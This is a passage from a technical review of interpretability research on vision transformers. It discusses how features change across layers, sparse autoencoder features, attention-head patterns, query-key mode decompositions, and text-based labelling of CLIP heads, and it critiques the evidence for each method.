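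Colours were the largest category in layer 1 of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Textures and materials were common in early and middle layers, and made up nearly half of the labelled units in the middle of the masked autoencoder. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed much the same trend.

The variety of labels also grew with depth, from fewer than 100 different labels in early layers to about twice as many in late layers, although the number of labelled units stayed roughly constant. In layer 1 of the ViT trained on labelled images, 19 units had the label "green", whereas a label in a late layer usually appeared only once or twice. Early colour features are therefore spread over many units. Dorszewski and colleagues did not test whether the 19 green units are connected to the same later neurons, so their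 shared label does not show that they form a group.

Two choices limit how these counts can be interpreted. The researchers kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer. This cutoff largely determines the number of units kept, about 310 to 330 per layer, so the counts cannot be used to compare how easy the layers are to interpret. The researchers also had no category for edges, lines or shapes. English has no everyday word for an edge tilted at 45 degrees, so a unit that detects one will get a poor label and probably be excluded. The method therefore cannot test the division between colour and edges, and it may overstate the share of colour in layer 1.

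### Features from sparse autoencoders

Because single units are often polysemantic, several groups have used sparse autoencoders, as Bozoukov did for InceptionV1. In a ViT, the autoencoder approximates each token as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers then interpret each direction by looking at the patches and images where it is strongest.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this to successive layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on labelled images. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. Their categories include line, shape, colour, texture, object, background and position, along with "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable" for features that fit no single description. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated these features easier to interpret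 than raw neurons in every layer.

In all three models, colour and line features were prominent in the early layers and object features in the late ones. Curve detectors also appeared early. In the ViT trained on labelled images, each curve detector in the second layer preferred a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. Other early features responded to a fixed row, column or patch of the image, whatever it contained. One detector for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner fell within a single patch. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some tracked vanishing points or the gap between two objects, which don't fit a simple progression from colours to objects.

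The same study traced how early features combine into later ones, using gradients to estimate how much each feature affects others in the next layer. Colour-contrast features in layer 0, the first layer, feed a line detector in layer 1, which feeds a curve detector in layer 2 and a more complex one in layer 3. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in a similar way.

In a second example, a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the strongest features in layers 0 to 5 represent green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape. This pattern is consistent with separate colour and shape paths that join in layer 9, but both paths could run through the same heads and MLP neurons, because the method averages over all tokens and does not examine heads or neurons individually. The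 example also covers only one image, and the diagram shows only the three most important features in each layer.

In contrast, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports little feature activity in the early layers of a larger DINOv2 model with 40 layers. At layer 24, most features respond either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features each respond to a whole family of classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The findings on early layers may differ partly because the studies examined features differently. The hand-labelling study found that early features are often active in only a few patches, sometimes just one, and are hard to recognise from whole images.

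### How firmly a feature belongs to a layer

The depth at which a feature appears is a loose guide to the depth at which the model computes it, because all of these autoencoders describe the token as it stands at a given layer, including what earlier layers added to it. A colour feature found in layer 5 may have been computed in layer 1. In the Granny Smith example, the most similar direction in the next layer was always part of the traced path, as one would expect if the model mostly passes features along. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* likewise reports that representations are more uniform across the layers of a ViT than across those of a convolutional network.

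*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, 2023) found that ViTs process local and global information in different orders depending on the training method.

Features can change layers while a model trains. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer ViT for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and fitted separate autoencoders to the class token at many combinations of layer and epoch. They tracked the layer in which each feature was easiest to detect as training went on. The deeper layers settled first. Features rarely moved to deeper layers, with never more than 4% doing so from any one starting point. Movement to earlier layers was more common, happened mostly early in training, and averaged about 2.5 layers where it was strongest.

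Features specific to one class increased from 70 of 825 active features (8%) at epoch 1 to 461 of 1,406 (33%) at epoch 300. However, Järve and colleagues found no notable relation between a feature's type and how it moved.

Järve and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over the image classes. If features progress from general to specific, those in later layers should respond to fewer classes. They did on a dataset with 10 broad classes, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000, later features responded to more classes. Järve and colleagues suspect this is because the autoencoder had only 960 features, too few to give each ImageNet class its own. If they are right, the same network can appear to become more or less specific with depth depending on how many features the researcher gives the autoencoder.

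Their use of the class token is another limitation, since the token may collect information late in the network. Ghiasi and colleagues kept it out of all attention in the first 11 layers of a ViT-B and inserted a constant in its place at layer 12. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.20% to 78.61%. The class token in early layers may therefore be a poor record of what the patches represent there.

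### Groups within a layer

Even a clear progression of feature types by depth would not show whether layers split into specialised branches, because it describes which features each layer contains, not how those features are arranged within it. Among convolutional networks, InceptionV1 progresses from colours and curves to dog breeds and has specialised branches, while ResNet-50 follows a similar progression without InceptionV1's four-way branches.

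An MLP block has no built-in divisions, so researchers have to find any groups from the connections between neurons or from their joint activity. To measure joint activity, they record all the neurons on many images and look for sets that tend to be active together. The 3,072 neurons of a ViT-B layer form about 4.7 million pairs, and many will be correlated by chance, so a comparison with shuffled data is essential. Other correlations come from the photographs themselves. Grass is both green and finely textured, for example, so a colour neuron and a texture neuron could often be active together without sharing any inputs or outputs. Artificial images in which colour and texture vary independently would avoid this problem.

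Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, looked for such structure among features instead of neurons. They trained an autoencoder to represent each output token of DINOv2 using eight of 32,000 directions. They then tabulated which features were active together and examined the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of it each independent pattern accounts for. The eigenvalues declined smoothly, without the gap after a few dominant values that a few separate blocks of features would produce. Fel and colleagues concluded that the features do not fall into clear clusters by joint activity. The decline differed from that in both random and shuffled data, so the structure is not purely due to chance.

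The features' directions show more grouping. Fel and colleagues ranked features by importance for segmentation, the task of dividing an image into objects and regions. The top 50 all respond along the outlines of things, such as animal ears and towers, and their directions lie close together. Features important for judging distance fall into three families, which respond to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes in fine detail. Some features for opposite things, such as white shirts and black shirts, have nearly opposite directions. Features of one type therefore sometimes share directions, but the similarity between two features' directions only weakly predicts whether they are active together (the correlation is 0.28).

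DINOv2 also separates some features by token. It has four register tokens, which do not correspond to any image patch, and hundreds of features are active only on them. Many of these features describe properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. However, the same heads and neurons process every token, so different tokens store different information, but the layers are not split into branches.

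The outline features might also lie close together in direction only because each combines a common "outline" component with something specific to the object, so their closeness isn't enough to make them a branch. Fel and colleagues also found that each direction is spread over many of the token's 768 entries, only slightly less evenly than a random direction would be. But those entries belong to the residual stream, and a single head or a small set of neurons can write a direction that involves all 768. Finding out which parts produce the outline features requires examining what each head and neuron writes.

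## What individual attention heads attend to

One way to study a head is to look at which tokens it attends to. The model computes attention weights for every image, so researchers can record and display them. They have found heads that match patches by hue, brightness or the angle of stripes, and others that attend by position regardless of what the image shows. But the weights show only where a head gets its information, so a head that attends by colour does not necessarily specialise in colour.

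### How queries and keys set the weights

In symbols, a head in ViT-B scores a pair of tokens xᵢ and xⱼ as

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64, where qᵢ = xᵢW_Q and kⱼ = xⱼW_K

The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

A(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₙ exp s(i, n)

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If a token could attend to only two others, a difference of 1 would give the higher-scoring one 73% of the weight, and a difference of 3 would give it 95%.

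A head's attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product, W = W_Q W_Kᵀ (*SVD-Attention*, 2026). In ViT-B, W is a 768 × 768 matrix with rank at most 64, because each query and key has only 64 entries. Rotating a head's queries and keys together changes the individual key entries but leaves W the same.

For one image, each head produces a 197-by-197 table of weights. Each row shows which tokens one token attends to, and researchers usually overlay it on the image as a heat map, called an attention map. With 144 heads, a single photograph gives 28,368 of these maps, so researchers need a way to condense them.

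### Heads that match hue, brightness and stripes

In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) plotted each head's queries and keys as points in a shared scatterplot, so that patches likely to attend to each other lie close together. To make distance track the dot product that sets the attention weights more closely, they shifted all the keys until their centre matched that of the queries, and rescaled queries and keys by reciprocal factors. Neither step changes the weights. In ViT-32, a model with 144 heads and patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the mean rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.873. They then reduced the points to two or three dimensions and browsed the plots for all the heads.

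To look for colour heads, they gave the model artificial images containing smooth gradients of colour or brightness in every orientation. Two heads stood out, one that arranged black-and-white patches by brightness and one that arranged coloured patches by hue. Similar patches lay together regardless of their position in the image, and the attention maps showed that patches attended most to others of the same colour or brightness.

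Yeh and colleagues' second set of images contained wave patterns of different frequencies and angles. One head sorted patches by frequency along one axis of the plot and by angle along the other. In images of concentric circles, patches attended to other patches with similar curvature.

These results resemble AlexNet's division between colour and black-and-white edges, but they are much weaker evidence. The researchers found these individual heads by browsing, and the tool displays only ten images per head for this model. They do not quantify how strongly a head prefers hue, how many other heads do something similar, or what one would see by chance.

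The scatterplots could mislead because they lack a chance baseline. In an image that contains only a colour gradient, patches differ mainly in colour, so even random query and key matrices would tend to spread them out in order of colour. The attention maps are better evidence, since patches attend to others of the same hue only if their queries and keys match. One expert Yeh and colleagues interviewed suggested plotting untrained transformers, which would provide the baseline. Another doubted the projections because reducing 64 dimensions to two distorts distances.

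The artificial images also make it hard to tell what these heads compare in photographs. A head that matches patches by overall similarity would look like a hue head if only hue varied. Different heads stood out for hue and for brightness, which suggests that they compare something more specific than overall similarity. To confirm this, researchers would need images in which colour, texture and position vary independently.

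### Heads that read from fixed positions

The evidence for positional heads is stronger. When Yeh and colleagues coloured each patch by its row or column, they found four heads in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0) in which patches attend to their nearest neighbour on the left, right, above or below. Similar heads in layers 3 and 4 attend along a whole row or column.

Walmer and colleagues looked for such heads in ViT-B models from six training methods. One model learned from labelled images and another was CLIP. DINO and MoCo learned to recognise altered views of the same image, and a masked autoencoder and BEiT learned to fill in missing parts. For every head, Walmer and colleagues centred each patch's attention map on that patch, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. Averaging blurs attention that depends on an image's content but keeps attention to a fixed offset sharp.

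In the averages, some local heads attend almost entirely to the patch's own position, some to a soft neighbourhood around it, and some to a strip along a row or column. Others, called Offset Local Attention Heads, attend to a spot beside, above or below the patch. All six models have these offset heads, and the published examples range from layer 2 in BEiT to layer 5 in the masked autoencoder (counting from 1). The evidence that they recur across models is stronger than it is for the colour and shape heads in CLIP.

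Walmer and colleagues argue that ViTs need offset heads. A convolution can easily detect that one feature lies directly to the left of another, because its filter has separate weights for each position. A ViT has no such built-in mechanism, and a head that attends evenly to a neighbourhood can register that a feature is nearby but not on which side. The argument is plausible. The presence of offset heads in six models shows that training reliably produces them, but it doesn't show that a ViT would fail without them.

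A group of offset heads can in fact act as a convolution. At position p, a 3×3 convolution computes

y(p) = Σ W_δ x(p + δ)

where δ runs over nine offsets and each offset has its own weight matrix W_δ. An offset head supplies one term of this sum, with a matrix of rank at most 64. Nobody would call the nine positions of a convolutional filter nine branches for different features, and the same applies to offset heads. They divide up space, as do the region heads in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, and one head can carry colour, edges and texture together from the neighbouring patch.

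Training affects where in the network local heads occur. Walmer and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head attends. In CLIP, DINO, MoCo and the supervised model, all heads in the last layers attend over long distances. In the masked autoencoder and BEiT, the late layers still mix short and long distances, probably because these models have to reconstruct every part of the image.

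### Thirteen attention patterns

In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to list every attention pattern that heads can form. They recorded the patch-to-patch weights of all 144 heads in a ViT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, which gave 144,000 tables. They reduced each table to its strongest weights, for example the top 1%, and trained an autoencoder to compress the result into a short code. They then plotted the codes in two dimensions, with similar tables close together.

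Many heads in early layers each had their own cluster, which contained the head's tables for all the photographs. Each of these heads therefore did much the same thing whatever the image contained. Tables from later layers formed one large, disordered cloud. Li and colleagues used this map to identify 13 patterns, each made up of one or more of four basic ones. The patterns are named for how they look in a table with a row for each patch that attends and a column for each patch it attends to.

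| Basic pattern | What a patch attends to | Where it often occurs | Depends on image content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Itself, or patches at a fixed offset | Early layers | No |
| Horizontal | Several patches in its own row | Early layers | No |
| Vertical | The same few patches as many other patches do, such as a cat's face | Late layers | Yes |
| Block | Other patches in the same region, such as the rest of the cat | Late layers | Yes |

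Four heads in layer 1 (counting from 0) each attend to a different neighbouring patch (right, below, left or above), and four heads in layer 2 do the same. Yeh and colleagues found neighbour heads in the same layers of a model with larger patches. Li and colleagues report consistent findings in three other ViTs.

The clusters come from an algorithm and are fairly objective, but the researchers chose the 13 patterns by eye and did not count the heads that show each one. The patterns also describe only geometry. A hue head would link patches of the same colour wherever they occur, so its table would look different for every photograph. It would probably end up in the disordered cloud, which means the study neither confirms nor contradicts the hue head in ViT-32, and the same is true of texture.

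Two case studies show how hard it is to label a late head from its attention map. In a photograph containing sunglasses and a jersey, the class token attended to the face through head 9 of the last layer and to the jersey through head 10. Removing head 9 lowered the probability of "sunglass", and removing head 10 raised it. In a photograph of an overskirt, the class token attended through head 9 to a fence in the background, and removing the head made the correct answer more likely. The label "face" would fit head 9 in the first photograph but not in the second. However, *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* reports steadier object and background roles among heads.

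Li and colleagues also measured how removing each head changed the output of its own layer. In layer 1, removing the head that attends to the patch above changed this output considerably for most images but barely changed the final prediction. They attribute the small effect on the prediction to a head in layer 2 with the same role. A single offset head can therefore be redundant, but they removed only one head at a time, so they did not test whether offset heads are necessary as a group.

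### Separating position from content

Position and content are hard to tell apart in an attention map because photographs tend to have sky at the top and the main object in the middle. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates them numerically. The researchers used 5,000 ImageNet images to study a ViT-B trained on labelled images and a DINOv2 model of the same size.

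Their first step splits the token at position p into three vectors:

x(p) = μ + μ_pos(p) + μ_con(p, image)

Here μ is the average of all tokens in the layer. The second term, μ_pos(p), is the average token at position p minus μ. The remainder, μ_con, varies from image to image and represents content.

As a check, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict each token's position. With full tokens, accuracy was almost perfect in early layers and fell to about 20% in the deepest ones. Accuracy was no better than chance when the classifiers used only the content part.

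The second result follows almost automatically from the method. Subtracting the average at each position gives all positions the same mean, so this kind of classifier cannot distinguish them. Content could still depend on position in other ways, for instance by varying more in the centre of the image than at the top. The position part also includes some content, since the average token at the top of a photograph partly reflects sky.

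The second step applies a singular value decomposition, as Voss and colleagues did with convolutional weights, to the query-key matrix W of each head. This gives 64 patterns, or modes, each with a query direction u, a key direction v and a strength σ. Apart from the division by √64, the score becomes

s(i, j) = Σₘ σₘ (xᵢ · uₘ)(xⱼ · vₘ)

A mode raises the attention score from token i to token j when token i points along u and token j points along v. For example, if u represents an eye and v a head, the mode increases attention from patches showing an eye to patches showing the rest of the head.

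The two directions can differ, which departs from the common idea that attention groups similar patches. The title of *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) states that idea directly. Pan, Philip and colleagues had already used this decomposition on many ViTs in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*. They found that early layers attend more to similar tokens, while late layers increasingly attend to dissimilar ones, especially in models trained to classify images. A search for heads that match similar tokens, as in the hue experiment, may therefore miss much of what later heads do.

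The third step combines the first two. It substitutes the three parts of each token into the formula for the score and measures the energy of every pairing in every mode, which is the squared size of what that pairing adds to the scores. Three pairings matter most:

- Content-content modes link parts of objects, such as an ear and a snout, largely regardless of where they are.
- Position-position modes produce spatial patterns, such as a sweep from left to right, whatever the image shows.
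- Content-position modes respond to particular content depending on where it is.

Each model has 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 modes. The researchers plotted every mode in a triangle whose corners stand for the layer average, position and content. Most modes lay near a corner, so each mainly involved one kind of information. When the researchers added up the modes within each head, the heads also fell into content-content, content-position and position-position types.

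In both models, pairings that involve content carried most of the energy, particularly in deeper layers. Content-position pairings had more weight in DINOv2 than in the supervised model in every layer. DINOv2's energy was also spread over many modes, while the supervised model's was concentrated in a few strong ones.

The evidence that modes specialise is clearer than the evidence that heads do. The paper gives no count of heads in each type and no comparison with random or shuffled weights. According to the appendix, the researchers scaled the energies so that each pairing's energies add up to one within every head. Summing these over a head's modes would give the same totals for every head, so the sorting of heads must rely on some other scaling, for which the paper gives no formula. In the appendix, the researchers attribute the finer specialisation to individual modes and note that different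 modes within one head support different pairings.

If so, a whole head may be too large a unit to label, since it could match some patches by content and others by position. But the modes are not separate branches, because the model adds their scores before the softmax. This produces a single set of weights for the head, which the head applies to one set of values. A mode for hue and a mode for position in the same head therefore cannot send separate information to later layers.

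The method also treats all content as one category, so it can distinguish heads that attend by position from heads that attend by content, but not colour heads from texture heads. The researchers suggest that one could split content further, for instance by class. Applying the same averaging to artificial images that vary colour and texture independently could produce a colour part and a texture part, and one could then measure the share of each in all 144 heads.

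### What attention maps leave out

The main objection to all this evidence is that a head's queries and keys determine where it attends but not what it copies. *Beyond Components* (2025) also relies on this distinction in its analysis of language models.

Suppose a head matches patches by hue, but its value matrix copies only texture. In a photograph of a red car in front of a red brick wall, its attention map would show red patches attending to red patches, but its output would blend the textures of smooth paint and rough brick, so later layers would get texture from it, not colour. Another head might attend evenly to the whole image and copy only colour. Its map would be uniform, but it would give later layers the average colour of the image, making it a better candidate for a colour head than the first.

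An attention map does not show what a head copies and writes back. That is the whole effect of a head in which each patch attends only to itself, because such a head moves nothing between patches. Head 8 of layer 0 in ViT-32 has this pattern, and its query and key matrices are nearly the same (correlation 0.94). One expert thought such findings could help decide which heads to prune. But in the ViT that Li and colleagues studied, a layer 0 head with the same pattern was among the most important in the model. Removing it pushed "macaw" out of the top five predictions for a photograph of a macaw.

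Attention maps can also suggest the wrong direction of information flow. In the head where patches attend to the one below, the bottom row has nothing below it and attends to the class token instead. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that information passes down the rows to the class token. But a token receives values from the tokens it attends to, so here the bottom row receives information from the class token. A simpler explanation is that a patch's attention weights must sum to one, so a patch with no suitable neighbour must still attend to something. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues found that many heads in the language model GPT-2 put most of their attention on the first token, which earlier work had interpreted as a default when a head has nothing relevant to attend to.

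Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is exploratory and leaves out the values. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* helps explain why two tokens interact, which an attention map does not, but it too analyses only queries and keys. Its content-content heads use content to decide where to read, but the analysis does not show what they copy from there.

In the late layers of CLIP, an attention map may reveal little about a head's role. Walmer and colleagues found that the average maps in the middle and late layers of CLIP and of the supervised model show sparse patterns that repeat across heads and layers and have no apparent spatial meaning. The features nevertheless keep improving in these layers, and Ma and colleagues' examples of specialised heads come from the last layer of a model of this kind. Averages over 5,000 images can hide differences that appear on single images, so the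 heads may attend less alike than the maps suggest. Even so, the clearest signs of specialisation by feature type in these layers come from the heads' outputs.

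## Describing what heads write with text labels

CLIP is trained to place images and text in one shared vector space, so researchers can describe what a head writes by finding phrases that match its output. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for 64 heads of a large CLIP model and found heads whose best descriptions concern shape, colour, texture or number. These labels are the best-known evidence that heads in a vision transformer specialise by feature type. However, a label usually describes only a small part of what a head writes, and the same kind of feature often appears in several heads.

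### Images and phrases in one space

CLIP has one encoder for images, here a ViT, and another for text. Training adjusts both so that the vector for an image points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its own caption, and away from the vectors for other captions. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(I, t) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the vector for image I and v is the vector for text t. CLIP classifies a photograph by encoding a phrase for every class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picking the phrase with the highest similarity to the photograph. The ImageNet accuracies for CLIP in this section were measured this way.

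The image vector u is the final class token multiplied by a learned matrix P. Since the class token is a sum of contributions, each contribution can be multiplied by P separately. For one head's contribution a(l, h), this gives P a(l, h), a vector in the same space as the text. Its dot product with v measures how far the head moves the image towards or away from the phrase.

Training aligns only the complete image vector with captions, though. It doesn't force a single head's contribution to resemble any phrase, so researchers have to test whether text describes a head well.

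### How TextSpan chooses descriptions

The algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, TextSpan, takes a head's outputs for many images and a pool of candidate descriptions. It first restricts the descriptions to the directions in which the head can write, and then repeats three steps:

1. Take the dot product of every description with every output, and compute how much the result varies from image to image.
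2. Select the description with the largest variance.
3. Subtract from all the outputs, and from all the remaining descriptions, whatever lies along the selected one.

The algorithm uses variance because a head that pushes every image equally towards "outdoor photo" does nothing to tell images apart.

Suppose a head writes (3, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1) for three images, and the only labels in the pool are "shape", with direction (1, 0), and "colour", with direction (0, 1).

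| Image | Head's output | Along "shape" | Along "colour" | Output after removing "shape" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | (0, −1) |

Both columns of dot products average zero, so the variance along "shape" is (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6 and the variance along "colour" is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. TextSpan therefore selects "shape" first, which explains 90% of the total variance, and selects "colour" in the second round. Anyone who read only the first label would call this a shape head, although it writes only colour for image 3.

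The order of the labels also depends on the images. If every object in the set had the same shape, this head would get "colour" as its first label.

The directions of real descriptions are rarely at right angles to each other, which affects every label after the first. If the direction for "colour" were (0.6, 0.8), TextSpan would still choose "shape" first, but subtraction would leave only (0, 0.8) of "colour", even though the list would still show the full phrase. Similarly, when a head's list begins with "A photo with the letter V" and continues with "A photo with the letter F", the second entry stands for the part of the F description that the V description does not cover.

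*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) shows that TextSpan is a slightly modified form of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing method. *Head Pursuit* takes a similar approach to models that generate text. It ranks their heads by relevance to a chosen concept and reports consistent specialisation in these models too.

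### Labels for 64 heads

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to a ViT-L version of CLIP, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Replacing the direct contributions of the first 20 attention layers with their averages barely changed accuracy, so the team labelled only the heads in the last four layers. In their notation, L22H1 is head 1 of layer 22, counting both from 0.

| Head | Apparent role | Some of its top five descriptions |
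|---|---|---|
| L22H1 | Shape | A semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| L22H11 | Colour | A charcoal gray color; sepia-toned photograph; image with a red color |
| L23H12 | Texture | Pointillism technique; woven basket design; houndstooth patterns |
| L23H10 | Counting | Image with six subjects; image with four people; the number fifteen |
| L22H8 | Letters | The letter V; the letter F; the letter D |
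| L21H4 | None | An image with dogs; a picture of a bridge; the letter R |

They checked some labels by retrieving the images that a head pushed most strongly towards its top description, and the images matched it. They also ranked images by how similar a head's outputs for them were to its output for a starting photograph. Given the same photograph, a colour head retrieved black-and-white objects and a counting head retrieved pictures of two objects. Heatmaps of the patches that contributed to each description were also plausible. In head L22H13, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France". This example also shows that labels can be loose, since a "location" head may be one that recognises landmarks.

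Other labels are open to the same question. The descriptions for L23H10 mix object counts with written numerals. Basile and colleagues call it a "numbers" head and report that it is highly active on two sets of digit images, which suggests that it responds to numerals at least as much as to the number of objects. They call L22H11 "grayscale", while Gandelsman and colleagues call it "colors". The five descriptions that the main text gives for the texture head, L23H12, appear in the appendix under L22H0, in the same order, so one of the two listings is probably a mistake.

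In the full lists, the top five descriptions for four heads (L21H0, L21H9, L22H10 and L22H11) all describe colour. In layer 21, the descriptions for H9 are mostly hues such as blue and pink, while those for H0 tend towards black and white, sepia and grey. Layer 22 has a similar pair, with hues in H10 and greys in H11. Both layers could be dividing colour between heads in this way, but the evidence is only five phrases per head.

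Many other lists have no obvious theme. The top five for L23H9 are a cathedral, a reptile close-up, a seagull, a clover and space exploration. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head captures a single property. They suggest this may be because some heads have no coherent role, the pool lacks the right description, or several heads have a clear role only when their outputs are added together. They also note that the labels cover only direct contributions.

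### How much of a head the labels describe

To test whether the descriptions capture what matters in a head's output, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that its selected descriptions could express, and replaced every other term in the sum with its average. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. Averaging the MLP terms alone reduced accuracy to 74.12%, so the restriction to text lowered it only a little further.

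This result is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems. A head computes only 64 numbers, so its outputs can vary in only about 64 directions. Almost any 60 distinct directions among those would reproduce most of the output, whatever phrases were attached to them. Consistent with this, Gandelsman and colleagues found that a pool of 28,767 descriptions written for particular ImageNet classes gave higher accuracy than the general pool when each head had few descriptions, but similar accuracy when each had 60.

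The pool of written descriptions gave higher accuracy than pools of common English words or random vectors at every size tested, from 10 to 60 per head. This means the descriptions fit the heads better than arbitrary directions do.

Still, a handful of labels cannot describe most of a late head. Basile and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the outputs of every head in this kind of model for 80,000 ImageNet photographs. In the last four layers, the strongest component explained only 9% to 11% of a head's variance on average, and it took about 60 components to explain 99%. No single direction can explain more than the strongest component, so the first label of a typical late head probably covers at most a tenth of its variance, compared with 90% in the invented example, and the five published labels together cover no more than about half.

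A head could still have a clear role if its remaining directions belonged to the same type. For example, a head would be very specialised if forty of its descriptions were about letters and each explained 2% of the variance, for a total of 80%. Checking this would require sorting all 60 descriptions by type and adding up the variance for each type, but the published lists include only five.

Basile and colleagues also used a method that allows for curved patterns in the outputs, and it needed only about 19 to 26 variables for these heads, rather than 60. TextSpan can only add straight directions together, so it may need many phrases to describe a head whose output depends on fewer properties.

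### Effects of the description pool

The labels also depend on which phrases are available. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for general descriptions of images, looked at the results, and then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The final pool had 3,498 sentences.

Extending the pool was reasonable, since a head for letters can have five letter labels only if the pool contains at least five letters. But the extension also makes the lists look more coherent specifically for properties the researchers had already spotted. A head for a property they had not spotted, such as transparency, would have had fewer suitable phrases and might have looked like a mixture.

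Place names may show the same effect. At least 12 of the 16 heads in layer 20 have a named place among their top five descriptions, often next to unrelated phrases. The descriptions for L20H5 include Samoa, the Colorado Rockies, "Urban nostalgia" and the letter K. Information about location may be spread over most of the layer, or the pool may contain so many place names that one of them often fits the leftover variation in a head by chance. Using a pool with equal numbers of phrases for each type of feature would help to distinguish these explanations, as would running TextSpan on randomly rotated outputs.

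TextSpan cannot test for AlexNet's split because its sentences describe whole photographs, and none of them matches an edge at a particular angle. The one-word labels for MLP outputs have the same limitation.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) raises another objection, which is that the user still has to interpret each list and the result can be ambiguous. A head with labels about backgrounds might represent the background itself or the link between a background and a class that often appears in front of it. Both kinds of head could get the same phrases, but removing one kind would have a different effect from removing the other.

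### Measures of consistency

Later studies have tried to replace this personal judgement with a score. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) introduces the Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well each head's TextSpan descriptions fit the concept label assigned to that head. The Concept Entropy of Ma and colleagues serves a similar purpose.

Both measures make heads easier to compare, but they are based on the text labels, so they inherit any bias in the pool of candidate phrases. They also ignore how much of a head's output its phrases explain, so a head whose five phrases all concern colour looks fully consistent even if those phrases explain only a third of what it writes.

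Basile and colleagues compared the labels with a property of the outputs themselves. For each of the 64 heads, they chose five descriptions with TextSpan and another five that best reconstruct only the head's strongest principal component. They then computed an agreement score:

Z = |s − μ| / σ

Here s is the similarity between the two lists, μ is the average similarity between the TextSpan list and the whole pool, and σ is the standard deviation. A high score means that the head's strongest component carries the same meaning as its overall labels. (Because of the absolute value, unusually dissimilar lists would also score high, but the high-scoring examples that Basile and colleagues show are similar.)

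| Head | Role according to Gandelsman and colleagues | Agreement (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| L22H8 | Letters | 4.93 |
| L23H12 | Texture | 2.96 |
| L21H11 | Geographic location | 2.73 |
| L22H1 | Shape | 2.24 |
| L23H10 | Counting | 2.09 |
| L22H11 | Colour | 0.58 |

The letter head is the clearest case, and both of its lists consist of letters. Of the 64 heads, 14 score above 2 and 29 score below 1. For those 29, the strongest component gives the label little support. Basile and colleagues suggest that the role of such a head is spread over several components, which may be true of the colour head. A low score could also mean that the head has no single role, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

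In the same study, Basile and colleagues tested whether a head behaves similarly on different kinds of images. They compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with its components on 13 other datasets, including satellite images, textures, handwritten digits and random noise. They matched the components from the two datasets one by one, gave stronger components more weight, and combined the results into a similarity score between 0 and 1.

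Heads in the earliest layers had almost the same components on every image set. Similarity declined with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads stood out for each set, in ways that were easy to interpret. A head with labels about seasons (L22H7) stood out on several sets of outdoor scenes, most of all on satellite images. The head for greys (L22H11) differed greatly between ImageNet photographs and black-and-white sketches of the same classes.

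Basile and colleagues conclude that the roles of specialised heads are surprisingly stable, and the evidence supports this for the heads they inspected. Most other late heads have low similarity, which means the main directions of their output change with the images, so a label based on ImageNet may not hold for a different image collection.

### Models without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so their outputs do not share a space with phrases. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore mapped the parts of other models into CLIP's space. They studied Swin, MaxViT and three models of ViT-B size: DeiT, trained on labelled images, and DINO and DINOv2, trained without labels.

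Once they had split a model's final representation into contributions c₁, c₂, and so on, they learned a linear map f for each part, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … ≈ z_CLIP

An unrestricted map could distort the labels. If a head writes mostly about shape and a little about colour, a map that stretches the colour direction could turn it into a colour head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore required that larger vectors stay larger after mapping, both within a part and between parts. They proved that only rotations and reflections, all scaled by the same factor, satisfy this requirement. In practice they trained the maps to minimise

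average of [1 − cos(Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first term rewards agreement with CLIP, and the second penalises any map that changes lengths or angles. The number λ sets the balance between them. Training uses ImageNet photographs but not their labels.

DeiT allows a check on the translation, because its classifier contains a vector for each ImageNet class in its own space. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on these vectors to get ten class names for each part without translation. They then translated the parts into CLIP's space and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's vectors for the same class names.

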